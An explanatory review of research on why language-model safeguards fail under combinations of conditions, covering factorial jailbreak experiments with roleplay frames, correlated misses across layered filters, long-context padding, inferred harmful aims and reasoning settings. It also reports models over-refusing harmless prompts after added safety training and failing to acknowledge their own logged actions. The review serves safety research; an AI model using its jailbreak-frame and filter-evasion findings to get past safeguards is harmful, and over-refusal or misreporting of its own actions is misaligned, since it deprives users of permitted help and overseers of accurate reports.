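# Why language-model safeguards fail only under certain combinations of conditions, and why such failures are hard to replicate

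## What a safeguard failure is and what it means for it to have several conditions

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that offer these models as chat assistants want them to help with nearly everything except a small set of harmful tasks, such as making weapons or breaking into other people's computers. A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from helping with those tasks. It may be training that teaches the model to decline, written instructions, or a separate program that checks the model's inputs and outputs.

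Many reported safeguard failures involve several conditions, such as a fictional setting, a role for the model to play, particular instructions about the answer, a long preceding text, and a particular model. The failure may disappear when one condition is removed, and it may not recur on the next attempt even when all of them are kept. We can't clearly answer whether such failures really depend on the combination, or why they are so hard to reproduce, until we know exactly what failed and what "combination" means.

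### How a request becomes a response

The user's message is only part of what the model receives. The chat software joins a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service, which the user usually does not see), the conversation so far and the new message. It splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes the sequence to the model. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again, repeating this until the response is complete.

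Because the model samples tokens at random, the same input can produce a refusal one time and an answer the next. How much the responses vary depends on settings such as the temperature. At low temperatures the model almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher ones it picks unlikely tokens more often. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a response as a function of the prompt and a set of settings that includes the system prompt, the temperature and the maximum length. People who report that a prompt broke a model usually leave out these settings. The prompt and the settings are all conditions, meaning features of the input, the model, the settings or the scoring that can change whether anyone observes a failure.

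### Where safeguards act

Developers spread safeguards over several stages, a strategy they call defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes measures that act during training, measures that developers add when they build the model into a product, and monitoring after release.

The first safeguard is training. In a common method, people rate the model's responses, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they rated higher, including refusals of harmful requests. A system prompt can add instructions, but these still work through the same model. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) argues that a model hardened by training is still a single layer of defence, and that instructions in the prompt do not add another.

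Filters are programs separate from the main model. An input filter checks the request before or while the model processes it, and an output filter checks the response. Most filters are classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into safe and unsafe. Some instead examine the numbers inside the main model as it processes the request. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), separate classifiers on inputs and outputs are now standard for the most capable models.

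Other measures depend on the user's account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, lists refusals, automated monitors, detection after the fact and bans. For accounts that the company rates as higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of requests about computer security. Two people who send the same prompt to the same product can therefore face different safeguards.

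### The model and the product

A model can fail by producing harmful help without the product failing, because the product fails only when that help reaches the user. The jailbreak tests in the Astra card run against the model alone, with the production safeguards off, and OpenAI notes that they measure only one layer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its computer-security jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% is not an estimate of how often a customer would get harmful help, because a classifier may still stop the answer and ordinary customers send far fewer adversarial prompts than the tests do.

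In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness, keeping the aim of each the same. Gemma-4-31B-IT, a model whose parameters anyone can download, refused 344 of them when they were worded bluntly but complied with a softer wording in at least one of eight sampled responses. Karne then ran four text filters over those 344, each set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts by mistake. The best filter let 153 through and the worst let through 321, so how many of the model's failures become failures of a product depends on which filter the product uses.

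A product can also fail even when no single response looks like a failure. OpenAI lists among its threats a user who assembles harmful work from permissible steps spread over several sessions or accounts. Outsiders also cannot always tell which layer of a product acted. *Beyond Training* (2026), which catalogues vendors' documentation, reports that Anthropic's server-side classifiers can halt a response independently of the model. If a prompt that worked yesterday no longer works, the filter may have changed even though the model has not.

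### Refusals, jailbreaks and the counting of successes

Suppose a bookshop runs a chat assistant whose system prompt forbids it to reveal the ending of any detective novel. A customer asks who the murderer is in a certain book, and the assistant refuses to say. The customer then puts the same question inside a frame, which is text around a request that sets a role, a scenario or instructions for the response. This time the assistant names the murderer. The framed message is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The spoiler stands in for harmful compliance, a response that gives the harmful help requested.

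The assistant might also neither refuse nor spoil the book. It might discuss the fog and the vicarage at length without naming anyone, or confidently name the wrong character. Harmful compliance is therefore narrower than not refusing, and researchers draw the line in different places. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) sorted responses into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, without scoring the quality of the on-topic answers. Karne used the labels complied, refused and deflected, and had harm graded in a second step; both graders found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344 requests that softer wording had unlocked. OpenAI reports a safe completion rate, which measures how often the response and any actions stay within its policies, so a harmless partial answer can pass as well as a refusal.

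The judge is the person, rule or other model that makes this decision. In the bookshop example, a rule that only checks for apologies would count the reply about the fog and the vicarage as a spoiler.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the judge scores an attempt as successful. If the customer asks about forty novels and learns the culprit in ten, the rate is 25%. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the name is misleading because the denominator is the number of goals, not the number of attacks. A one-shot rate uses one sampled response per novel. A best-of-k rate uses k responses and counts a novel as spoiled if any of them reveals the culprit, so it can be much higher for the same assistant.

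### Three claims in one word

In logic, a conjunction is true only if all its parts are true. Someone who calls a safeguard failure "conjunctive" could be making any of three different claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

One claim is that every condition is necessary for the failure. The invented figures below show the rate of harmful compliance on a single attempt for two conditions, a fictional setting and an assigned role.

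| | No assigned role | Assigned role |
|---|---|---|
| No fictional setting | 0% | 0% |
| Fictional setting | 0% | 40% |

The failure disappears when either condition is removed. The two together are still not sufficient, since most requests in the last cell get no harmful answer. The table also doesn't show that the role is necessary in general, because an untested third condition might have the same effect. The zeros are reliable only if they come from many trials, because a true failure rate of 5% will produce no failures in 50 independent attempts about one time in thirteen.

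A weaker claim is that the conditions together do more than the sum of their separate effects. The figures are again invented.

| | No assigned role | Assigned role |
|---|---|---|
| No fictional setting | 2% | 10% |
| Fictional setting | 12% | 60% |

Neither condition is necessary here, since failures occur in every cell. The role alone adds 8 percentage points and the setting alone adds 10. If these effects simply added together, the failure rate with both conditions would be 20%, a third of the actual figure. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one condition depends on which others are present. Here, the role adds 8 points without the setting and 48 with it.

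Whether two conditions interact depends on the scale used, which reports of jailbreaks seldom mention. The role multiplies the base rate by five and the setting multiplies it by six, and 2% times five times six is 60%, so the two conditions act independently on a scale of ratios. On a scale of odds, which many statistical models use, independence predicts about 43%, so some interaction remains. Someone worried about how many harmful answers get out will care about the change in percentage points, regardless of the ratios.

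Both tables show a conjunctive failure in the ordinary sense, meaning one that is rare or absent under each condition alone and common when several hold together. Telling the tables apart requires results from all four cells, which a factorial experiment provides by testing every combination of the chosen conditions. Someone who sees a striking failure in everyday use has only a single response from the bottom right-hand cell.

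The remaining claim concerns the product: several layers of defence must all fail at once. If any layer can block the answer, this is true almost by definition, and what matters is how improbable the joint failure is. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual arithmetic. If the layers fail independently, their probabilities of missing an attack multiply, so that two layers which each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1%. For layers that do not fail independently, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact expression for two layers that see the same input:

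P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If both rates are 10% and the correlation is 0.5, the pair misses 5.5% of attacks, more than five times the 1% it would miss if the misses were independent.

Layers can fail together for a single reason, in which case this claim holds but the other two do not. In Karne, softer wording made the model more likely to answer and the filters less likely to flag the request, apparently because both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Of the 21 possible pairs among seven filters, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would if their misses were independent. The best pair cut the misses from 153 to 108 but raised more false alarms. At that higher false-alarm rate, the best single filter missed 116, so the pair missed only eight fewer requests.

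Alotaibi and Ahmed are more cautious about the cause. They attacked two small open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, behind seven safeguards and found substantial correlation between the safeguards' failures. But two independent runs of the same attack on a model with no added safeguard also succeeded on much the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that. Some requests are easier to get answered than others. Their main comparison also let the attacker write a new prompt for each safeguard, so it shows which requests can get past both safeguards in a pair, not whether a single prompt can. The results may not carry over to current products, but the distinction between requests and prompts does. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biological topics separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards.

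### An early account with two causes

Much later work starts from a 2023 paper on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, in which Wei and colleagues proposed that safety training fails in two ways. Under competing objectives, a prompt sets the model's training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly against its training to be safe. Under mismatched generalization, a request arrives in a form that the model learned to understand from its vast general training data but that the much narrower safety training never covered. Both causes lie in the training, and either could be enough for a given failure, so this explanation does not make failures conjunctive in any of the senses above. In the paper's tests, combined techniques tended to succeed more often than single ones, though not always by more than the sum of their separate effects. One combination of three techniques succeeded on 56% of 32 requests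 to GPT-4, compared with 22%, 25% and 34% for the techniques separately and 3% for the bare requests. Adding each technique's gain over the bare requests to that 3% would predict 75%. On Claude v1.3, the same combination reached 66% against a predicted 54%. Each request accounts for about three percentage points, and the tests included no pairs of the three techniques, so the results don't show which techniques depended on which.

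## Experiments that vary the parts of a fictional frame

Wei and colleagues did not test techniques in pairs. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) fill this gap with a factorial experiment on frames that ask a model to play a role.

### One request in eight versions

The researchers wrote four frames, each casting the model as a professional working on a document or an exercise, and divided each into three parts. The persona comes before the request and gives the model an identity and an assignment. The scenario surrounds the request and presents it as an event in the story. The response instructions come after the request and set the task, the rules and the form of the answer. Including or omitting each part gives eight versions of every request. The wording of the request and the included parts stays the same across versions, as does the order of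 the parts.

The experiment used 257 requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test refusals. It paired each request with a harmless one on the same topic to check whether the frames still allowed useful answers. The main results cover three small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model gave one response per prompt and always picked the most likely next token, so the results are rates for a single attempt, without randomness from sampling.

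Another model then classified each response as a refusal, harmful compliance or neither. A response counted as harmful compliance if it gave concrete help, even partial help, towards the harmful aim. The third category covered safe discussion, irrelevant text, empty answers and fragments with too little content to help anyone. The table shows averages that weight every model, benchmark and frame equally.

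| Parts of the frame present | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

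Refusal rates do not fully predict how often models give harmful help. The models refused almost equally often whether the prompt combined a persona with a scenario or a scenario with instructions, but they gave harmful help about 15 percentage points more often with the instructions. In the version without instructions, a quarter of the responses neither refused nor offered anything of substance. A judge that looked only for refusals would have rated the two versions as almost equally dangerous.

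### Testing for an interaction

Adding the persona alone to a bare request raises the rate of harmful compliance by 3.7 percentage points. The scenario alone raises it by 5.4 points, and the instructions alone by 12.5. The complete frame produces harmful compliance on 80.2% of requests, compared with the roughly 35.5% expected if the three effects were additive.

Because the scale matters, the calculation is worth repeating with odds, the probability of harmful compliance divided by the probability of any other outcome. The bare request has odds of 0.16. Each on its own, the persona multiplies these odds by 1.33, the scenario by 1.48 and the instructions by 2.22. If the three effects were independent on this scale, the complete frame would have odds of 0.71, a rate of about 41%. Multiplying the rates instead of the odds predicts 47%. The observed rate is higher than both predictions.

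Most of the effect appears when only two parts are combined. For the scenario and instructions together, adding their separate effects predicts a rate of 32% and multiplying odds predicts 35%, but the observed rate is 65.8%. The other two pairs also exceed both predictions, by 18 to 28 percentage points. The full set of additions shows the same pattern.

| Part added | To a bare request | To one other part | To both other parts |
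|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | +3.7 | +31.2 (scenario), +24.5 (instructions) | +14.4 |
| Scenario | +5.4 | +32.9 (persona), +39.4 (instructions) | +29.3 |
| Instructions | +12.5 | +33.3 (persona), +46.5 (scenario) | +29.7 |

Each part has its largest effect when exactly one other part is present, and there is no sign of a further jump that requires all three. If the extra effects of the three pairs were added together, the complete frame would reach 118%, which is impossible. The equivalent calculation with odds gives 95%, still well above the observed rate. For these frames, "conjunctive" therefore refers to the effect of combining any two parts.

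### Removing one part

Removing the persona from the complete frame lowers harmful compliance from 80.2% to 65.8%, removing the scenario lowers it to 50.9%, and removing the instructions lowers it to 50.5%. All three figures are far above the 13.9% for a bare request, so no single part is necessary for the frame to raise compliance. The three drops total 73.4 points, more than the 66.3 points the complete frame adds, so the frame's effect is not simply the sum of a separate effect from each part.

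Testing a single request can mislead anyone who tries to diagnose a jailbreak by deleting pieces of it. Suppose someone removes the instructions from a complete frame that has worked and tries one request again. On average, about half of requests still get harmful help without the instructions. The tester could therefore wrongly conclude that the instructions are irrelevant if this request gets harmful help, or that they are essential if it doesn't.

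The persona seems the most dispensable part, since it adds only 14.4 percentage points once the scenario and instructions are in place. Part of the reason is that only 34.2% of responses are not yet harmful at that point, which limits how much the persona can add. Whether its effect is smaller in a fuller frame depends on the measure. The persona cuts the share of responses that are not harmful by 39% when added to the scenario alone, by 33% when added to the instructions alone, and by 42% when added to both, so by this measure its effect does not shrink. But it roughly quadruples the odds of a harmful response when added to the scenario alone, triples them when added to the instructions alone, and only doubles them when added to both.

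### What the averages hide

The 13.9% rate for bare requests is an average across two benchmarks with very different results. The three models gave harmful help on 0.5% to 4.5% of bare requests from AdvBench and 14.5% to 35.4% of those from HarmBench. With the complete frame, the rates were higher on AdvBench (85.9% to 92.2%) than on HarmBench (67.9% to 75.8%). The failure therefore depended on the frame much more on AdvBench than on HarmBench, where many requests got harmful help without it.

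Pooling such different groups can also distort a test for interaction. These figures are invented:

| | Neither condition | Either one alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| Model B | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Average | 20.5% | 24.5% | 45% |

For Model A, multiplying odds predicts about 49% with both conditions, so there is practically no interaction on the odds scale. Model B does not respond to the conditions at all. Averaging the two models creates an interaction that neither has, since the same calculation on the average row predicts 29%, far below the 45% in the table.

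Some of the gap between 41% and 80.2% in the real data may have arisen in this way, but the gap between 35.5% and 80.2% can't have, because the average of differences in percentage points always equals the difference between the averages. The comparison by addition is therefore safer evidence, although it describes an average and doesn't show how many of the models and frames share the interaction.

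The persona's effect varies between models, so its average can mislead. Chowdhury and colleagues generated further responses for tests that edit the models' internal states, and the unedited baselines allow a comparison for single models and frames. These baselines cover 258 AdvBench requests, two of the four frames and four models, the fourth being Qwen3-14B. Adding the persona to scenario and instructions raised harmful compliance by 10 to 14 points in three of the eight pairings of model and frame, and lowered it by 2 to 12 points in the other five. Both Qwen models gave less harmful help with the persona, in both frames, while Gemma gave more. A different judge scored these responses than those in the main table, so the sizes are not directly comparable, but a general claim that the persona "adds 14 points" would get even the direction wrong for most of these pairings.

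### How far to trust the labels

The paper's main text reports averages over all four models, which resemble the three-model figures but are not interchangeable with them. Without a persona, the scenario adds 35.0 points more when the instructions are present than when they are absent (95% interval 32.9 to 37.0). With a persona, it adds 9.2 points less (interval 6.9 to 11.4). On these figures, the persona slightly reverses the interaction between scenario and instructions.

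The narrow intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of requests and are calculated as if every label were correct. But the judge marked 9,302 of the 58,496 responses as uncertain, and it had counted most of those as harmful compliance. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated how the results would change if every uncertain response, and every response in the "neither" category, could be relabelled in whichever direction weakened a result most. Either interaction could then be positive or negative, though this is an extreme assumption and not an estimate of how often the judge was wrong. If only the "neither" responses can be relabelled, the interaction without a persona stays positive, at 11 points or more.

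Even under the extreme assumption, adding the scenario to the instructions raises harmful compliance by at least 9.9 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raises it by at least 17.9. It is therefore fairly certain that each part has an effect when the other is present. Each part probably has a larger effect with the other than alone, but this conclusion depends on a judge whose labels people have not checked on a representative sample.

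In the later batch of responses, the judge also labelled answers to harmless counterparts of AdvBench requests. When the frame included the scenario and instructions, with or without the persona, the judge marked between 20% and 43% of these answers as harmful compliance, depending on the model. The frame may have led the models to produce harmful content that the request did not ask for, or the judge may have mistaken ambiguous material for harm. The paper's data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, some of the harmful compliance counted in the main table may have little to do with the request.

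Nobody has independently validated the counterparts either. The researchers found two defective counterparts in the wider AdvBench set, one of which was still harmful, but neither is among the 257 pairs in the factorial experiment. The rates in the main table come only from the harmful requests, so the defects don't affect them.

### What the design leaves open

Each part contains several elements. The instructions, for example, combine a task, a set of rules and a format, and the experiment does not show which of these causes the effect. The parts also keep fixed positions, and removing one shortens the prompt, so an apparent effect of a persona could come partly from having more text before the request. Replacing the removed part with neutral text of the same length would have tested this.

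The researchers wrote the four frames themselves, drawing on earlier jailbreaks, and the models are small. In Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model from the same family, harmful compliance rose from 2.5% on bare AdvBench requests to 34.2% with one of the complete frames. The 8B model reached 82.2% with the same frame when tested on about half of those requests. The two tests also differed in scoring and permitted response length, so size is not the only possible explanation for the gap, but the rates in the main table are clearly a poor guide to other models.

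The paper also compares bare requests with framed ones, a comparison that is easy to confuse with the factorial experiment. It covers all four models and uses 520 AdvBench and 400 HarmBench requests. Depending on the model and benchmark, refusal rates range from 41.0% to 99.4% for bare requests and from 0% to 10.4% for framed requests, averaged over the frames. But for the Llama and Qwen models, only the bare requests came with a one-sentence system message, so the drop in those models' refusal rates can't be attributed to the frames alone.

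Gemma provides a partial check because its chat format does not accept system messages, so only the frame changed. Its refusal rate on AdvBench still fell from 52.7% to 4.2%. The factorial experiment avoids the problem by handling the system message the same way in all eight versions.

Even the refusal rates for bare requests differ between the two experiments. Gemma refused 52.7% of bare AdvBench requests in the before-and-after comparison and 98.8% in the factorial experiment. The before-and-after comparison covered more requests and recognised Gemma's refusals by matching phrases, whereas the factorial experiment used a model to judge them.

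### Claims that the fiction was real

The frames so far place a real request inside a fiction. *VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did the reverse by telling models that their actions in a fiction had really happened. Eight models acted as criminals in a text-based simulation, planning and carrying out tasks such as theft and sabotage. The researchers then showed each model the log of its own run and asked multiple-choice questions about it. In one question, they listed three actions from the log and asked whether the model had produced all, some or none of them.

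The experiment crossed two kinds of claim. The reality claim was that a user had acted on the model's plans in the outside world, and a stronger version added that investigators had records and other evidence. The responsibility claim was that blame would depend on whether the user or the model had devised the plan. Three levels of the reality claim (none, plain and with evidence) and two of the responsibility claim gave six conditions. The log and the listed actions were the same in all six.

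In this experiment, a model counted as refusing if it chose the option to decline or failed to return a valid answer. No one was asking it for harmful help at that point, so a higher refusal rate does not mean that a safeguard worked better. The experiment is relevant to conjunctive failures because it shows how claims about a situation combine, and in which models.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused in 4.5% of runs with neither claim and in 73.2% with the strongest version of both. Six models from other companies refused in 0% of runs under every condition. Claude Haiku 4.5 already refused in 91.8% of runs with neither claim, which left little room for an increase. A researcher who tested only Sonnet would therefore have reported a large framing effect that a researcher who tested only one of the six other models would have failed to replicate.

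The rise from 4.5% to 73.2% compares only two of the experiment's conditions, so it doesn't show whether the claims' effects depended on each other. The rate at which Sonnet correctly acknowledged all three actions is more informative.

| | No responsibility claim | Responsibility claim |
|---|---|---|
| No reality claim | 87.5% | 34.8% |
| Reality claim with evidence | 16.1% | 6.2% |

Either claim alone sharply lowers acknowledgement. The responsibility claim lowers it by 52.7 points on its own but by only 9.9 points when the reality claim is already present. Acknowledgement already being low doesn't fully explain the smaller drop, because the responsibility claim divides the odds of acknowledgement by about 13 without the reality claim and by about 3 with it. The claims interact as substitutes, with each having less effect when the other is present. This is the opposite of a conjunctive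 effect, and a test of only the conditions with neither claim and with both claims would have missed the difference.

The claims also affected the models that never refused. Tang and colleagues asked whether the reality claim was credible. With the evidence added, GPT-4.1 rated it credible in 87.2% of runs and Qwen3-Max in 84.0%. Adding the responsibility claim cut these figures to 46.8% and 7.5%, while DeepSeek-R1's barely changed, from 94.5% to 96.4%. Sonnet almost never rated the claim credible, so its refusals did not depend on accepting the story as true. A condition can change one kind of response without changing another, so it is risky to conclude from refusal rates alone that the frame had no effect.

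### Framings that change several things at once

Factorial designs require many trials, and many studies instead compare a few whole framings. In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3) to deflect 80 claims with rhetorical fallacies, such as attacking the person who made the claim. Kanke used 15 prompt templates in seven framings and sampled five responses for each combination of model, claim and template, which gave almost 24,000 responses.

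Every claim appeared in every template, so the study can separate the effect of a claim's content from the effect of its framing. The content made little difference. Averaged over models and templates, refusal rates ranged from 19.3% to 30.3% across claims. GPT-5.5's refusal rate ranged from 0% to 100% across framings, while DeepSeek and Grok rarely refused under any framing.

The study provides much weaker evidence about which part of a framing mattered. The framing with the fewest refusals casts the model as a teacher, gives the purpose as helping students recognise manipulation, and asks for an example instead of a usable reply. It differs from the plain request in role, purpose and form of answer. Any one of these, or two together, could account for the difference in refusals, and no template tests them separately. Kanke therefore attributes the result to the structure of the request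 as a whole.

The meaning of a low refusal rate also depends on the form of the answer. Under the teaching framing, 89% to 99% of responses named the fallacy alongside the example. Providing a labelled example for a classroom is not obviously harmful compliance, so refusals may have fallen partly because the task was more acceptable. Two models judged the responses and agreed closely on refusals, but no person checked a sample of their judgements.

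A few of the templates do differ by a single sentence, which allows a cleaner comparison. One such sentence is a statement that the user is running a political campaign. When the prompt named the fallacy, adding this sentence raised Claude's refusal rate from 37.6% to 85.2% and GPT-5.5's from 32.8% to 100%. When the prompt asked for a deflection without naming a fallacy, it raised Claude's rate only from 67.5% to 72.0%, but GPT-5.5's from 2.0% to 90.8%.

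So the effect of one sentence depended on the rest of the prompt, and in opposite directions for the two models. The reason is harder to establish, because the prompts without a named fallacy always mentioned a particular opponent, while most of the prompts with a named fallacy did not.

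## Experiments on the length and position of text

Some of the effects that Chowdhury and colleagues measured may come from the length that each part adds to a prompt. Their frames were short, but models now accept far longer inputs. According to *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025), the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once, grew from about 2,000 in GPT-3 to 2 million in Grok 4 Fast.

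### Four kinds of length

A failure blamed on a long context could have several causes. The simplest is irrelevant padding, such as a chapter of a novel in front of a question about tax. Padding doesn't change the meaning of the request, but it could still weaken a safeguard if safety training used mostly short inputs, or if the model connects distant pieces of text poorly. It could also make the model worse at every task, including harmful ones.

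A conversation with many earlier turns is different because it contains the model's own replies. If the model has already given part of an answer or refused, it may keep doing the same. The system prompt also gets further away with each turn, so a role or rule that it sets may lose influence. If the user presses for harmful help throughout, a longer conversation also means more pressure on the model.

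In a long input, the harmful aim may not appear in any single passage, so the model can recognise it only by combining several. Extra text may make this harder, but refusals could also fail on short inputs because the aim is unstated.

A story that runs for many pages or turns could strengthen its fictional frame by giving the model many examples of itself answering in character. It could instead weaken the frame by putting a lot of text between the instruction that set up the character and the model's next answer.

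### Padding around a task

Hadeliya and colleagues studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps by calling software tools. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark with harmful and harmless tasks and simulated tools. They chose the easiest version of its 44 harmful tasks, which includes step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, to make sure that difficulty was not the obstacle.

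The researchers then added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task description. The padding was random tokens, passages of fiction, factual text related to the task's general subject, or descriptions of other tasks. They used a rubric to score how much of each task the agent completed, and another model to judge whether the agent had refused.

The main results on refusal come from random tokens placed after the task.

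| Model | Refusal of harmful tasks as padding grows | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rises from about 5% to nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens | Falls from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Falls from about 80% | Falls to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dips slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumps near the limit of its context window | Falls by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stays very high up to 150,000 tokens, the longest padding tested | Stable, but tested only up to 10,000 tokens |

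Only Grok's refusal rate fell substantially, and the size of the fall is unclear. The paper's abstract gives a rate of about 10% with 200,000 tokens of padding, but the main text describes the rate as halving, which would leave it near 40%. GPT-4.1-nano's rate did not rise steadily, since it was lower at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000. These results show that padding does not consistently weaken or strengthen refusal.

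The comparison between models is rough. The researchers used a different judge and a stricter definition of refusal for GPT-5. They also reached some models through an intermediary service, so they could not tell a model's refusals from the effects of a provider's filter. The lengths are also approximate, because models split text into tokens differently and the researchers adjusted the random padding only for DeepSeek.

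### When lost ability looks like safety

With 200,000 tokens of padding, Grok refused fewer harmful tasks, but it could no longer complete even harmless ones, and its score on harmful tasks fell sharply. It failed at most of the harmful tasks it no longer refused, so harmful compliance did not rise by as much as refusals fell.

GPT-4.1-nano's results could mislead in the opposite direction. Its score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of the original, which looks like a large gain in safety, but its score on harmless tasks also halved. Refusals rose, reducing the share of harmful tasks that the model attempted from 95% to 60%, or to 0.63 of what it was. If its performance on the tasks it attempted also halved, its score would fall to roughly 0.63 × 0.5, or 0.32 of the original. This matches the observed fall, and by this estimate lost ability accounts for slightly more of it than refusal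 does.

The calculation is only a rough guide. An agent that refuses halfway through a task can still earn partial credit, and refusals may explain part of the lower score on harmless tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. For instance, a model that has lost track of its task might reply that it cannot help, and a judge could count this as a refusal. Any safety that comes from lost ability will disappear once a newer model handles long inputs better.

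Some refusals also came too late to prevent every harmful step. In a small share of the refused tasks, the agent called at least one tool before it stopped. This share grew with the length of the padding, especially for Grok. Refusal rates do not distinguish these cases from refusals at the outset.

The position and kind of padding also affected how much of the harmful task the agents completed, though the published comparisons do not cover how often they refused. For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok, padding before the task reduced completion less than padding after it. The researchers suggest that padding after the task forces the model to connect its current step to an instruction far back in the text, but they did not test this explanation. GPT-4.1-nano completed the most when the padding was fiction, followed by related factual text, random tokens and other tasks. Grok showed no such order.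 The fiction was unrelated to the task and gave the model no role, so its ranking is not evidence about the effect of fictional frames.

### Aims that the model has to infer

A harmful request is still stated explicitly when padding is added around it. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) compared explicit requests with inputs that only implied the same aim. They tested 15 models on 100 AdvBench requests. Each input ended with the same neutral question and contained either no added text or enough text from unrelated books to reach 16,000 or 64,000 tokens. The table shows average rates of harmful compliance, combining the results for three ways of implying the aim.

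| Length of input | Aim stated | Aim inferred |
|---|---|---|
| No added text | 0% | 45% |
| 16,000 tokens | 4% | 57% |
| 64,000 tokens | 5% | 58% |

With no added text, harmful compliance is 45 percentage points higher when the model must infer the aim than when the input states it. Length has a much smaller effect, and nearly all of it appears by 16,000 tokens. Adding 64,000 tokens raises compliance by 5 points when the input states the aim and by 13 points when the model must infer it, so length and inference interact by about 8 points on average.

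The interaction between length and whether the aim is stated or inferred depends on measuring harmful compliance in percentage points. In relative terms, length increases compliance by less than a third when the model must infer the aim. When the aim is stated, length raises the rate from zero to 5%. The data therefore don't show that length multiplies the danger of inferred aims in particular.

Fu and colleagues report that the overall pattern is statistically robust and also holds across the full set of 520 AdvBench requests, but individual models differ. Length raised harmful compliance more for inferred aims than for stated ones in ten of the 15 models, and less in the other five. Two open-weight OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20b and GPT-oss-120b, account for much of the average interaction, which shrinks from about 8 points to less than 3 without them.

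Models might also give different answers to inferred aims because they fail to find or combine the relevant passages. To check this, the researchers built matching inputs with harmless aims. GPT-oss-20b correctly inferred 95% to 100% of the harmless aims at every length. Over the same range of lengths, its compliance with inferred harmful aims rose from 11% to 52%. It could evidently combine the passages, so the problem was its failure to refuse the harmful aims they implied. Two other models showed a similar pattern.

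In the same check, GPT-oss-20b's accuracy on harmless requests that were stated outright fell from 95% with no added text to 75% at 64,000 tokens. The model may therefore have missed some of the harmful requests that were stated outright too. Fu and colleagues counted a response as unsafe only if the judge gave it the top score on a five-point harmfulness scale, so a response that missed the request would count as safe, just as a refusal would.

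Fu and colleagues varied the position of the relevant passages and found little sign that it mattered. Earlier research, by contrast, had found that models often use information in the middle of a long input less well than information at either end.

### More reasoning before the answer

Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the user or developer can set how much. Fu and colleagues varied this setting for GPT-oss-120b, one of the two models most affected by length.

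| Reasoning effort | Harmful compliance with no added text | Harmful compliance at 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 28% | 88% |
| Medium | 9% | 60% |
| High | 8% | 37% |

All the figures are for inferred aims. Longer text raises the failure rate by 60 percentage points at low reasoning effort and 29 at high effort, so anyone trying to replicate a long-context failure needs to know the reasoning setting as well as the prompt. The low-effort figures may contain an error, because the paper gives an average safe rate of 27% across the three lengths, but rates of 72% and 12% at two of them would make the average at least 28% if each length counts equally.

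The researchers also classified the reasoning that GPT-oss-20b wrote on inputs of 16,000 tokens. At low effort, the model combined the passages without recognising the harm in 72.7% of cases, compared with 13.0% at high effort. The share of cases in which it warned about the harm but complied anyway fell less, from 20.3% to 10.0%. More reasoning seems to help mainly with recognising the harmful aim, but this correlation in the written reasoning doesn't prove that better recognition caused the refusals.

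Additional safety training led to more refusals of harmless prompts. Fu and colleagues tested two safety-trained versions of a smaller reasoning model. Neither complied with any harmful request that was stated outright, but when the model had to infer the harmful aim, one version complied in 18% of cases and the other in 45%. In a separate test, they refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless prompts, respectively, compared with 1.6% for the original model.

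### Many turns with a persistent user

Earlier exchanges can affect a model even when someone has simply written them into the prompt. Fu and colleagues cite 2024 research on "many-shot" prompts, in which attacks could succeed more often as the number of examples increased. Real conversations are harder to study because each message depends on the replies before it.

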